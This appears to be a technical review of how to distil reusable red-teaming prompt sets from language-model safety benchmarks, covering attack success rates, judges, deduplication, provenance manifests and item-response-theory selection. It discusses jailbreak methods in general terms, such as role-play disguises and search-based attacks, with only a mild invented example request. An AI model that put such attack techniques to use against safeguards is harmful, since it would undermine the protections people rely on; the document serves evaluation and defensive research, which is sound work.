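# Distilling reusable red-teaming prompts from existing safety benchmarks: methods, coverage gaps and overfitting risks

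## What is condensed, and for what purpose

A safety benchmark for language models is a collection of prompts that ask for output the developer does not want the model to produce, together with a rule for deciding whether the model produced it. Developers and outside researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and find weaknesses. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of openly available safety datasets, counted 144 by December 2024, of which 112 were for evaluation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running modern suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 model responses, and most of those responses add little to a comparison between models. This has led to interest in distilled sets, which are small, fixed sets of prompts that testers can run on every new model.

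### From a request to a score

A benchmark entry starts from a seed request, which is a harmful request stated plainly. A mild, invented example is "Write twenty fake five-star reviews for my café." A model with ordinary safety training may well decline, so a tester reworks the request into an attack prompt (a jailbreak), for instance by using role-play to present the reviews as part of a story. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then compares the model's response with the seed request and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The right verdict is 1 if the model writes the twenty reviews, and 0 if it tells a story about a dishonest café owner but leaves the reviews out. The judge needs to see the seed request to distinguish these cases, because both responses answer the attack prompt.

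*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists hazards (what harm the response would do) separately from attack mechanisms (how the prompt gets past the refusal) because any mechanism can be combined with any hazard. A small set of prompts can therefore cover many hazards but few mechanisms, or the reverse.

Attack success rate is the share of prompts that draw a response the judge calls harmful. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, give a formula which, for a model M and a set of N prompts, comes to

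$$\mathrm{ASR}(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(g_i,\, M(p_i)\big)$$

where g is a seed request, p the attack prompt built on it, M(p) the model's response and J the judge's verdict. If 50 of 200 prompts draw harmful responses, the rate is 25%. Lower is safer, with one catch: a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. Over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, does not show up in this number at all.

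The formula also leaves open several choices that can matter as much as the prompts, including the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from generating 392 responses per request and passing the most promising one to the judge, while the lower score came from a single response per request. The two percentages therefore measured different things. Even a prompt that works on only 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

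Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing how much text the model generates could also move the attack success rate by up to 30% under the crude text-matching judges of earlier work. Better judges still make mistakes, and those mistakes may affect models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both produce harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of responses from each. If the judge mostly misses harm in one model and mostly raises false alarms on the other, their expected scores are 46% and 60%. Anyone building a fixed prompt set therefore has to fix the number of tries, the response length and the judge as well, and check the judge's errors on each model.

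### Where the prompts usually come from

Three benchmarks often serve as raw material. AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, consists of 500 harmful strings that a model should never output and 500 harmful instructions that it should never follow. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that include an image, and a standard procedure for running attacks and judging the results.

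*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 5,694 prompts for 314 risk categories taken from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The categories reach well beyond crime and weapons. One prompt, for example, gives the model a fictional customer's finances and asks it to decide on a loan. The judge scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for assistance, and the headline figure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1. Subtracting this rate from 1 does not give the attack success rate, because ambiguous responses count as neither refusal nor assistance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing models in isolation with single exchanges, a limit that any subset of it will share.

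Safety datasets often reuse prompts from older ones. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from earlier datasets. Two distilled sets with different names may therefore derive from much the same seed requests.

Most models now rarely give unsafe responses to the older seed requests when these are sent unmodified. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested them on ten models and found average attack success rates of 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. Attack prompts, which disguise such requests, are more effective. When Maple and colleagues ran one collection of seed requests plain and then disguised, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This is why much of the work on distilled sets concerns attack prompts rather than plain requests.

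### A fixed set or a fresh search

The alternative to a fixed set is to run a new search for attacks on each model. Software tries a prompt on the target model, observes the response, revises the prompt and tries again. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models' safeguards, separates the two approaches by whether the method observes the target. A request that a language model rewrites once, without seeing a reply, therefore still counts as fixed.

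Testing with a fixed set of prompts takes far less computation than searching for new attacks on each model. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the search they found most effective against robust models needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce a single attack prompt against a small model. At that rate, 200 seed requests take one processor about 67 hours for each model tested. A fixed set of the same size needs 200 responses and 200 verdicts per model. Its builders may well have run a search too, but only once. Timm and colleagues considered such searches feasible for a handful of prompts but prohibitive for their full test, so they left them out.

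A fixed prompt set also makes it easier to compare models fairly. A fresh search gives each model different prompts and often a different amount of computation, and Zhang and colleagues point out that small changes in the search settings can shift the result considerably. A higher score may then mean that the model is weaker or that the search happened to find better prompts. A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, though these aren't necessarily neutral. If the builders chose prompts by watching how certain development models responded, the set may work better on those models and their relatives than on others. Builders usually check for this by running the finished set on held-out models, which played no part in the selection.

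A fresh search ages better than a fixed set of prompts because it adapts to whatever the developer has changed. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public attack prompts to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote most of the techniques they borrowed. Plain requests also become less useful over time. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined already responded safely at least 95% of the time, which leaves little room to tell those models apart by their raw scores. Fixed attacks also tend to fail against the best-defended models, where a search can still succeed. A high attack success rate is a concern even on an old set, but a low one is much harder to interpret.

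### Several things called distillation

The simplest method called distillation is to select a subset of an existing benchmark's prompts without writing new ones. Spagliardi and colleagues do this with item response theory, a statistical model that estimates each prompt's difficulty and how sharply it separates safer from less safe models. The result is a shorter HarmBench or AIR-Bench that keeps the original wording and, at best, the original range of subjects.

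Zhang and colleagues use "distilling" to mean generating many attack prompts and keeping the best. They start from 200 seed requests in HarmBench, apply published attack methods to them, and select the prompts that succeed against several development models. The final set has 500 prompts, so it is larger than the seed list. They condense the output of the attack methods, and the set can contain disguises that no earlier benchmark had.

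Researchers can also condense attack techniques rather than prompts. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) extracts 6,366 mentions of attacks from the research literature and merges them into 2,521 distinct groups. Much of the reduction comes from merging different names for the same attack, since one well-known attack appeared under 29 names. The paper then sorts the groups into a taxonomy of 507 types, 106 of which are placeholders for attacks that none of the papers mentioned, and places the types in a 24-cell grid according to the attacker's goal and the defence the attack bypasses. Grouping by mechanism in this way produces attack families.

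Someone still has to write prompts from a catalogue of techniques before it can serve as a test, and the number of possible prompts can again become very large. Timm and colleagues reduced public attacks to 67 building blocks, calculated that these have more than 100 million valid combinations, and tested 1,500 of them.

The operations above differ from knowledge distillation, the older and better-known use of "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs. They produce a list of prompts or a catalogue of techniques and leave every model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say they borrowed the term from knowledge distillation and from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial examples.

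### What a small set is for

People want small sets for at least four reasons, and the reasons pull in different directions.

Some people want to rank models, for example to decide which one to buy. Prompts that every model refuses or every model answers are useless to them. Others want to find failures, and they need proof that harmful behaviour can happen and examples for engineers to study, but no ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a legitimate use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), to which their warnings about comparing percentages mostly do not apply.

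A developer may also want to compare each new version of a model with the last. For this, a breakdown of the results is more useful than the total score. When Timm and colleagues tested two successive versions of xAI's Grok, the newer one had fixed the weaknesses that their hand-built attacks had found in biology, but the other four subject areas were as vulnerable as before or more so, and an overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology.

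The fourth use is training data, which conflicts with the other uses because a prompt that a model has been trained on can no longer be used to test how it handles something new. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on anything equivalent in meaning. Training also requires more than attack prompts, since the developer has to supply the response the model should have given. Only six of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed consisted of model conversations written as good examples for training.

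A small invented case shows how far ranking and failure-finding can diverge. Four prompts go to three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Prompt 2 | safe | harmful | harmful |
| Prompt 3 | safe | safe | harmful |
| Prompt 4 | safe | safe | safe |

Over all four prompts the attack success rates are 25%, 50% and 75%, so A is the safest model and C the least safe. If the budget covers only two prompts, the best pair for finding failures is prompts 1 and 2. They draw five harmful responses out of six, more than any other pair, and catch every model at least once. However, B and C both score 100%, so this pair can't rank them. Prompts 2 and 3 are better for ranking the models, because they give 0%, 50% and 100% and are the only pair that recovers the full order, but they miss model A's failure on prompt 1. Prompt 4 belongs in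 neither pair because it draws no harmful responses. It could still be useful for comparing versions of a model, since a developer would want to know if a new version answers a request that the old one refused.

The same tension appears in some real data, but not all. Zhang and colleagues compared a random selection from their pool with the prompts that had broken the most development models. Choosing by success raised the average attack success rate on ten held-out models from 53.1% to 81.8%. It also lowered separability, which is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for attack success do not overlap. Separability fell from 39 of 45 pairs (86.7%) to 32 (71.1%), because scores bunch together near the top once most prompts break most models. In their multi-turn version, however, the set with the highest success rate also separated the most pairs, so a builder who needs both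 properties has to measure both.

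## Assembling the pool and removing repeated prompts

A distilled set can only contain prompts that were in the candidate pool, so early decisions about sources, labels and repeats limit what the finished set can measure. The pool can be large; *RedBench* (2026), for example, merges 37 datasets into 29,362 samples. The builder has to choose sources and check their licences, find out which prompts come from older benchmarks, convert the harm labels to one scheme, remove near-duplicates, and record where each prompt came from.

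### Sources and licences

The review by Röttger and colleagues is a good place to look for sources because it records 23 facts about each of its 144 datasets, including format, origin and licence. Many of the datasets don't suit an attack pool. 33 test for social bias and 23 deal with moral or social values, while 53 cover safety broadly and 25 cover one narrow safety topic. The review lists only 13 datasets since August 2023 with prompts explicitly designed to get past safety training. English is the only language in 113 of the 144.

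A dataset's size is a poor measure of how much it adds to the pool. The review lists 42 datasets with at most 1,000 entries and 21 with at least 100,000, and many of the large ones were generated from templates or by language models. One bias dataset combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce roughly 460,000 test cases. A random sample of the full pool would come mostly from a few such datasets, so it makes sense to cap the number of prompts from each source.

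Most licences are permissive. Röttger and colleagues found the MIT licence on 58 datasets, Apache 2.0 on 23, and variants of the Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires credit, on 43. However, 15 datasets prohibit commercial use, which matters to a company that wants to test its own product, and another 15 had no licence. Publishing a dataset without a licence does not give others permission to use it, but this can be easy to fix. Röttger and colleagues wrote to the creators of every unlicensed dataset, and at least five added a licence.

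The builder should also download the data before relying on it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, compared published descriptions of Hausa, Swahili and French safety data with the files available online. One paper described 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were available. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that was supposed to contain them did not exist.

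### Tracing borrowed prompts

Safety datasets now borrow prompts from older datasets much more often. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 10 of the 43 datasets from 2023 did so, compared with more than half of those from 2024. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench among the main derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared four benchmarks in *SafetyFlow* and found that around 30% of the prompts in each were redundant, with AIR-Bench highest at 40%. They also point out that SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, includes prompts from an earlier one called Do-Not-Answer. Their pool of ten benchmarks includes both, so some Do-Not-Answer prompts probably entered it twice.

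A prompt that enters the pool through three sources has three chances of selection, and if all three copies remain, it counts three times in the attack success rate. The repetition can also make it look as though three teams independently thought the request important, when two of them copied it.

Onuoha and colleagues use counting rules that also work well for attack prompts. A dataset counts once, however many languages it covers. A study that reruns existing prompts without releasing new ones doesn't count as a dataset. If someone merges and relabels older collections, the merged version counts once and the auditor records its chain of sources, so that the originals' items aren't counted twice. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items came from three collections already in the audit. Treating it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

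### Putting the labels on one scheme

Prompts pooled from different datasets usually have harm labels that don't match. Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten incompatible schemes in the datasets they audited, from an offensive-or-not label to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. *RedBench* addresses this problem by reconciling its 37 sources under one taxonomy of 22 risk categories and 19 domains. *UnifiedBench*, a smaller student project from 2026, merges AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench into 810 prompts under seven categories derived from a framework by NIST, the US standards institute.

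A claim that a pool covers every category means little unless the reader knows how many categories there are. A pool can fill all seven categories in *UnifiedBench* and still leave many of AIR-Bench's 314 empty.

Matching labels by name is risky because the same word can mean different things in different datasets. Onuoha and colleagues map a label only if its published definition fits the new category. If a label spans two categories, they record it under both and flag it. For instance, one Hausa dataset has an "offensive" label that covers both hate speech and harassment. If a label fits no category, they mark it as outside the scheme. They also keep the original label word for word so that anyone who disagrees with the mapping can redo it.

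*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, into an Arabic benchmark, using the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Several cases were harder to classify. One source, X-Safety, mixes types of harm with styles of attack, and ten of its 14 categories ended up under "Others". Role-play, for example, is a style of attack rather than a hazard, so a pool needs a separate column for each.

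AdvBench, by contrast, has no harm labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues used a safety classifier to suggest labels, then had experts review every prompt. The experts found that prompts the classifier had labeled politically sensitive consistently belonged under defamation. This systematic error would have been hard to notice in the totals.

Checking each prompt takes a lot of work, so some builders map whole categories instead. *DANGERLENS* (2026) assigns each old category to a new one and moves all its prompts there, without relabelling them individually. This is quick and consistent, but any mislabelled prompt stays mislabelled. Some practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported finding labelling errors in the datasets they reused. According to the same study, reusing a dataset also usually means adopting its definition of harm. A reasonable compromise is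 to map by category, have people check a random sample from each category, and fully review any category whose sample contains many errors.

Benchmark builders sometimes drop a category because nobody can score it reliably. Abdelnasser and colleagues excluded specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because a response may count as safe if it tells the user to see a professional, and current classifiers could not judge this consistently. The decision is defensible, but it narrows the benchmark's coverage before prompt selection begins.

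### How similar is too similar

Exact copies are easy to remove. To find near-copies, builders commonly run every prompt through an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then scores how similar each pair of lists is, with 1 for identical texts. The builder chooses a threshold and treats pairs that score above it as duplicates.

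A duplication rate means little without the similarity threshold used to calculate it. Golchin and Wetter tested a range of thresholds on AdvBench and HarmBench, counting a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the same dataset reached the threshold. Over 11% of AdvBench was duplicated at a threshold of 0.99, over 45% at 0.95, and about 89% at 0.85.

As a baseline, they ran the same check on random samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, matched in size to each safety dataset. At 0.85, 16% of HarmBench was duplicated, against 3.5% of its maths sample. For AdvBench, the figures were about 89% and 6%. This is good evidence that the safety prompts repeat their wording more than the maths problems do. It is weaker evidence about whether they test the same things, because a maths problem about trains and one about apples can look quite different and still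 need the same sum.

A builder would also delete a smaller share of prompts than the duplication rate, because one prompt from each group of duplicates would stay. AdvBench has 520 prompts in this analysis, and 45% of them, or 234, are duplicates. The builder would delete 117 of those if they came in pairs, or 233 if they were all versions of one request.

Even with a fixed threshold, the result can depend on the order in which the software processes the prompts. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, software that keeps A first will delete B and keep C. If it keeps B first, it will delete both A and C. To make the pool reproducible, its builder should publish the order or the rule for choosing which copy to keep.

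No similarity threshold is correct everywhere, because different embedding models spread their scores differently. The AI agents that Zhu and colleagues used to build their benchmark tended to choose 0.9, which left too many repeats, so the researchers set it to 0.75 by hand. The final benchmark had 23,446 prompts, compared with 46,534 without deduplication. Rather than copy the 0.75, it is safer for other builders to read a sample of pairs at several similarity levels and put the threshold where readers stop seeing the same request twice.

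Prompts with similar wording can test different things. For example, "Write twenty fake five-star reviews for my café" and "Write twenty fake one-star reviews for the café next door" share most of their words, but the second attacks a competitor and may belong under defamation. A model could refuse one request and comply with the other.

Attack prompts make duplicates harder to identify. If a tester puts 50 different seed requests into the same long role-play story, the prompts may look like near-duplicates because most of the text is the story. Two prompts may also look unrelated when they contain the same seed request, one in a story and the other in code. Builders can avoid both mistakes by comparing seed requests only with other seed requests and recording the attack mechanism separately.

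Some collections contain near-copies on purpose. One of the sources in *SalamahBench* has direct harmful requests, indirect versions of them, and harmless requests derived from them. The harmless ones test for over-refusal, and they work because they resemble the harmful ones. Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote each of their 8,270 requests in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and found that some models stay safe across the varieties much better than others. Removing requests with the same meaning would have deleted five-sixths of the benchmark and made this comparison impossible.

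Golchin and Wetter take the stricter view that a group of near-identical prompts expresses one malicious intent, so a single response is enough to test it, and that the repeats inflate safety scores. Their argument is convincing for AdvBench, where the repetition seems to serve no purpose, but less so as a general rule, because their own rewording experiment shows that phrasing alone can determine whether a model refuses.

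### Counting overlap instead of deleting it

A builder who is reluctant to delete prompts can keep them and estimate how much independent evidence they provide. Timm and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, use a formula for this called the effective sample size:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w}}$$

Here w is the list of weights, one per prompt, and R is a table of the similarity between every pair of prompts, with a 1 where a prompt is paired with itself. The bottom line multiplies each similarity by the two prompts' weights and adds up the results.

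For example, suppose a pool has ten prompts with a weight of 1 each, in two groups of five. The similarity is 0.8 within a group and 0 between groups. The numerator is 10² = 100. In the denominator, each group contributes five 1s for prompts paired with themselves and 20 entries of 0.8 for the other pairings (each pair is counted twice), so its total is 5 + 16 = 21. The two groups add up to 42, and 100 ÷ 42 is about 2.4, so the ten prompts count as slightly more than two independent ones. The result would be 10 if the similarity within groups were 0, and exactly 2 if it were 1.

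For 500 prompts in groups of five, again with a similarity of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 119. If half the prompts draw harmful responses, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 500 independent prompts. With the wider margin, a difference between two models that seemed clear might no longer be distinguishable from chance.

This calculation is exact only if R contains the correlations between the *verdicts* on each pair of prompts and all the verdicts have the same variance. Two prompts can have similar wording and different outcomes, so a table of text similarities gives only a rough estimate. Raw embedding scores can make that estimate far too low, because many embedding models give even unrelated texts a score well above zero. If every pair in a pool scored 0.5, the effective sample size would stay below 2 even with a million prompts.

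Timm and colleagues compare attacks by their building blocks rather than their text. Each candidate is a combination of blocks, and the similarity of two candidates is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks they contain between them. Two attacks with three blocks each that share two blocks have a similarity of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Before comparing candidates, they remove any block that appears in all of them, so that it doesn't make them all look alike. They also weight candidates unequally, by the estimated chance that each passes both a quick screening test and a longer confirmation test. The formula therefore measures how many distinct successful attacks they have, and they use it to estimate what finding one would cost an attacker. Someone building a prompt set can use the same formula but needs weights and similarities suited to a different question.

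### Automating the pipeline

*SafetyFlow* is an attempt to hand most of this work to AI agents. Zhu and colleagues began with about two million texts, of which 47.6% came from existing benchmarks, 30.9% from language models and 21.5% from websites. Six agents then worked through them in sequence:

1. The ingestion agent put the texts into one format, kept eight languages and removed anything under 24 characters.
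2. The categorisation agent built a taxonomy and sorted the prompts into it. Asking a language model to invent the categories gave different results each time, so the researchers had the agent merge the taxonomies of three existing benchmarks.
3. The generation agent wrote more prompts for categories that had few.
4. The augmentation agent paraphrased prompts in different roles and tones and translated them into the eight languages.
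5. The deduplication agent removed prompts with a similarity above 0.75.
6. The filtration agent tried the remaining prompts on a random selection of models and removed those that failed to draw a harmful response.

A seventh agent can disguise the prompts further at test time. The finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts in 7 broad areas, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. It took about 94 hours to build, whereas the researchers estimate that comparable benchmarks usually take over a month.

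The process was only partly automated. People chose the similarity threshold and wrote the tools the agents had to use, and the overall success rate was still only 60%, so a builder should expect to restart it. Two million texts make about two trillion pairs, and the researchers gave up on a further check for prompts with the same sentence structure because it would have taken too long. Prompts from a shared template could therefore remain in the pool if their subjects differed enough.

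The researchers also removed one agent at a time to see what each contributed. Removing augmentation made the final benchmark only about 2,100 prompts smaller, although augmentation added about 9,100 when deduplication was switched off. The deduplication agent seems to have removed most of the added paraphrases and translations, which is a reason to decide early whether translations count as repeats.

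Filtering had a much greater effect on the scores. Without it, the benchmark had 69,436 prompts and the safest and least safe models were 12.7 percentage points apart, compared with 33.4 points in the finished version. However, the models used for filtering have become development models, because their responses determined which prompts stayed. The filter also removes plain requests that current models refuse, although these are still useful for comparing versions of a model. Marking such prompts as easy and leaving them in the pool would be better, because each distilled set could then include or exclude them according to its purpose.

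Automated tools can also drop prompts unintentionally. Abdelnasser and colleagues report that the model used to create one Arabic dataset refused to translate some of the English prompts, which left the dataset milder than the original. They therefore retranslated the English source. Any pipeline that uses a language model should log the items it fails to process, since the most harmful requests are the most likely to go missing.

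### A record for every prompt

All of these decisions are easier to check and reverse if each prompt has its own entry in a manifest, a table that travels with the pool. *DANGERLENS* keeps one with each prompt's origin and original category. Onuoha and colleagues go further and record 31 fields for each language in a dataset, including a written reason for every decision to include, exclude or flag it. An entry for the café request might look like this (the datasets are invented):

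| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seed request | Write twenty fake five-star reviews for my café |
| Attack mechanism | None (plain request) |
| Immediate source | Dataset B, version 1.2, item 417 |
| Earliest known source | Dataset A, item 88 |
| Licence | Dataset A: attribution required; Dataset B: MIT |
| Original label | "Deception" |
| Label in the pool | Fraud; checked by one person |
| Near-duplicates | Items 1,032 and 2,761, similarity above the chosen threshold |
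| Decision | Keep; the other two ask for the same thing |

The builder can use the immediate source to know where to look for a corrected version, and the earliest source to see that this prompt and another from Dataset A are not independent. The licence field also shows that Dataset B offers the prompt under MIT terms, although Dataset A released it on condition of credit, so the safe course is to credit both datasets.

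Deleted prompts should also stay in the manifest, with the reason each was removed. If the builder later finds that the threshold was too low or a label was wrong, they can restore the affected prompts without reassembling the pool.

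## Choosing prompts that reproduce a full benchmark's ranking

Prompts chosen for ranking should put models in the same order as the full pool would, with far fewer responses. Most methods start from a table of past verdicts, with one row per development model and one column per prompt. For AIR-Bench and 82 models, that table has about 467,000 cells. In this literature, a 1 usually marks a safe response, whereas attack success rates use 1 for a successful attack.

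### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Here language models take the place of pupils, and prompts take the place of exam questions. Spagliardi and colleagues apply the two-parameter version to safety prompts:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P(safe) is the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt. The model's general level of safety, θ, is called its ability in the literature. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

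If a prompt has a discrimination of 2, a model one unit below the prompt's difficulty responds safely 12% of the time, and a model one unit above does so 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so a single response to that prompt is weak evidence about which model is safer.

Fitting software estimates all these values together by searching for the ones that make the observed table of verdicts most probable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. On all eight, statistical tests rejected a simpler version that gives every prompt the same discrimination. Within each benchmark, the fitted discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten.

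Ability estimates have two advantages over raw scores. They stay on one scale even when models answer different prompts, and they separate models whose raw scores cluster near perfect. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models respond safely more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues found that the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart in ability, a large gap that comes from only about 43 unsafe responses by one model and one by the other.

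### How much a response is worth

Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down the estimate of a model's ability:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

P is the probability of a safe response from the formula above. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain. If a model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty, P is one half and the information is a²/4. This is 1 for a prompt with a = 2 and 1/16 for a prompt with a = 0.5, so a tester would need sixteen prompts with a = 0.5 to get as much information as one with a = 2.

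This advantage holds only for models near the prompt's difficulty:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information at a = 2 | Information at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 |

At a distance of three units, the blunt prompt is almost four times as informative as the sharp one. A set of sharp prompts of similar difficulty would rank the models in the middle well and the others badly.

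Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total, so halving the error takes four times the information. Adding information this way assumes that verdicts on different prompts are independent for models of equal ability. Near-copies break this assumption, so builders should remove them before fitting.

### Choosing a new prompt after each response

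Adaptive selection uses Fisher information to tailor the test to each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, developed the version that Spagliardi and colleagues apply to safety. It works like this:

1. The software starts with an ability estimate of 0 for the new model.
2. It finds the unused prompt with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate.
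3. The tester sends that prompt to the model, and the judge returns a verdict.
4. The software updates the estimate, upwards after a safe response and downwards after an unsafe one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the tester has spent the budget or the standard error is small enough.

Stopping at a fixed precision can save many responses, because some models are harder to place than others. When Hofmann and colleagues used a commonsense test to track one model through its training, the number of questions needed varied from about 20 to more than 80.

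The method also tends to avoid faulty questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, an adaptive selection of 100 questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. Strong and weak models alike tend to be marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key, so its discrimination is low. A safety prompt whose responses the judge often misgrades should have low discrimination for the same reason, unless the judge's mistakes favour some models over others.

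Adaptive selection gives each model its own list of prompts, so it doesn't produce a distilled set. A developer who wants to know which requests a new version handles worse than the old one needs the same prompts for both. Adaptive selection also makes testers wait for each verdict before sending the next prompt, whereas they can send a fixed set all at once.

### Choosing one set for every model

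Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways to choose a fixed set. Three of them use the fitted item response model.

*Total Fisher* adds up each prompt's information over all the development models and keeps the prompts with the highest totals. It doesn't account for what the other chosen prompts already measure, so it can select prompts that give information mostly about the same few models.

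*Marginal Fisher* builds the set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Suppose the set so far gives model A information of 4 and model B information of 1, so their standard errors are 0.5 and 1. One candidate would add 1.2 for A only, and another would add 1 for B only. Total Fisher picks the first because it adds more information. Marginal Fisher picks the second because it reduces the sum of the standard errors to 1.21, compared with 1.44 for the first.

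The *difficulty-balanced* version of marginal Fisher first sorts the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty and then draws from each group in turn.

Anchor Points and DISCO don't use item response theory. Both originally relied on the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which companies with closed models often don't reveal, so Spagliardi and colleagues adapted them to use safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Anchor Points groups prompts that tend to get the same verdicts from the same models and keeps the most central prompt of each group. A model's score is then a weighted average in which prompts from larger groups count for more. The best 20 prompts aren't necessarily among the best 40, so anyone who wants a larger set has to run the selection again.

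The adapted DISCO keeps the prompts on which models disagree most. It ranks a prompt highest when half the models handle it safely and lowest when they all do. The rule's weakness is that it can keep two prompts that divide the models in exactly the same way.

The last method, drawing prompts at random, is the baseline. All six fixed methods, including random choice, produce a reusable set as long as the builder keeps the list of prompts.

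### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested the methods on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests (a short screening set), SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety) and the biology part of WMDP (multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with bioweapons). They had verdicts for 29 to 82 models per benchmark. In each trial they set aside ten models at random, used the rest to fit the parameters and choose the prompts, and checked how well the chosen prompts ranked the held-out models. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 splits.

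Two scoring decisions affect what the rankings mean. The researchers counted a response as safe only if the judge gave it the top grade, so an ambiguous response on AIR-Bench counts as unsafe. On WMDP, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model can look safer simply because it knows less biology.

The researchers compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their target was 0.90. A subset would exceed that target even if it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through all ten models, because the correlation would still be 0.94. A subset that reaches 0.90 can therefore separate safe models from unsafe ones, but it can't establish which of two neighbouring models is safer.

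The table shows the correlations at the smallest tested subset size at which adaptive selection reached 0.90. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that benchmark's row shows the point where the researchers stopped.

| Benchmark (models; prompts) | Subset | Adaptive | Total Fisher | Marginal Fisher | Difficulty-balanced | Anchor Points | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
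| AIR-Bench (82; 5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (77; 1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (77; 400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (29; 11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (77; 100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
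| WMDP biology (29; 1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

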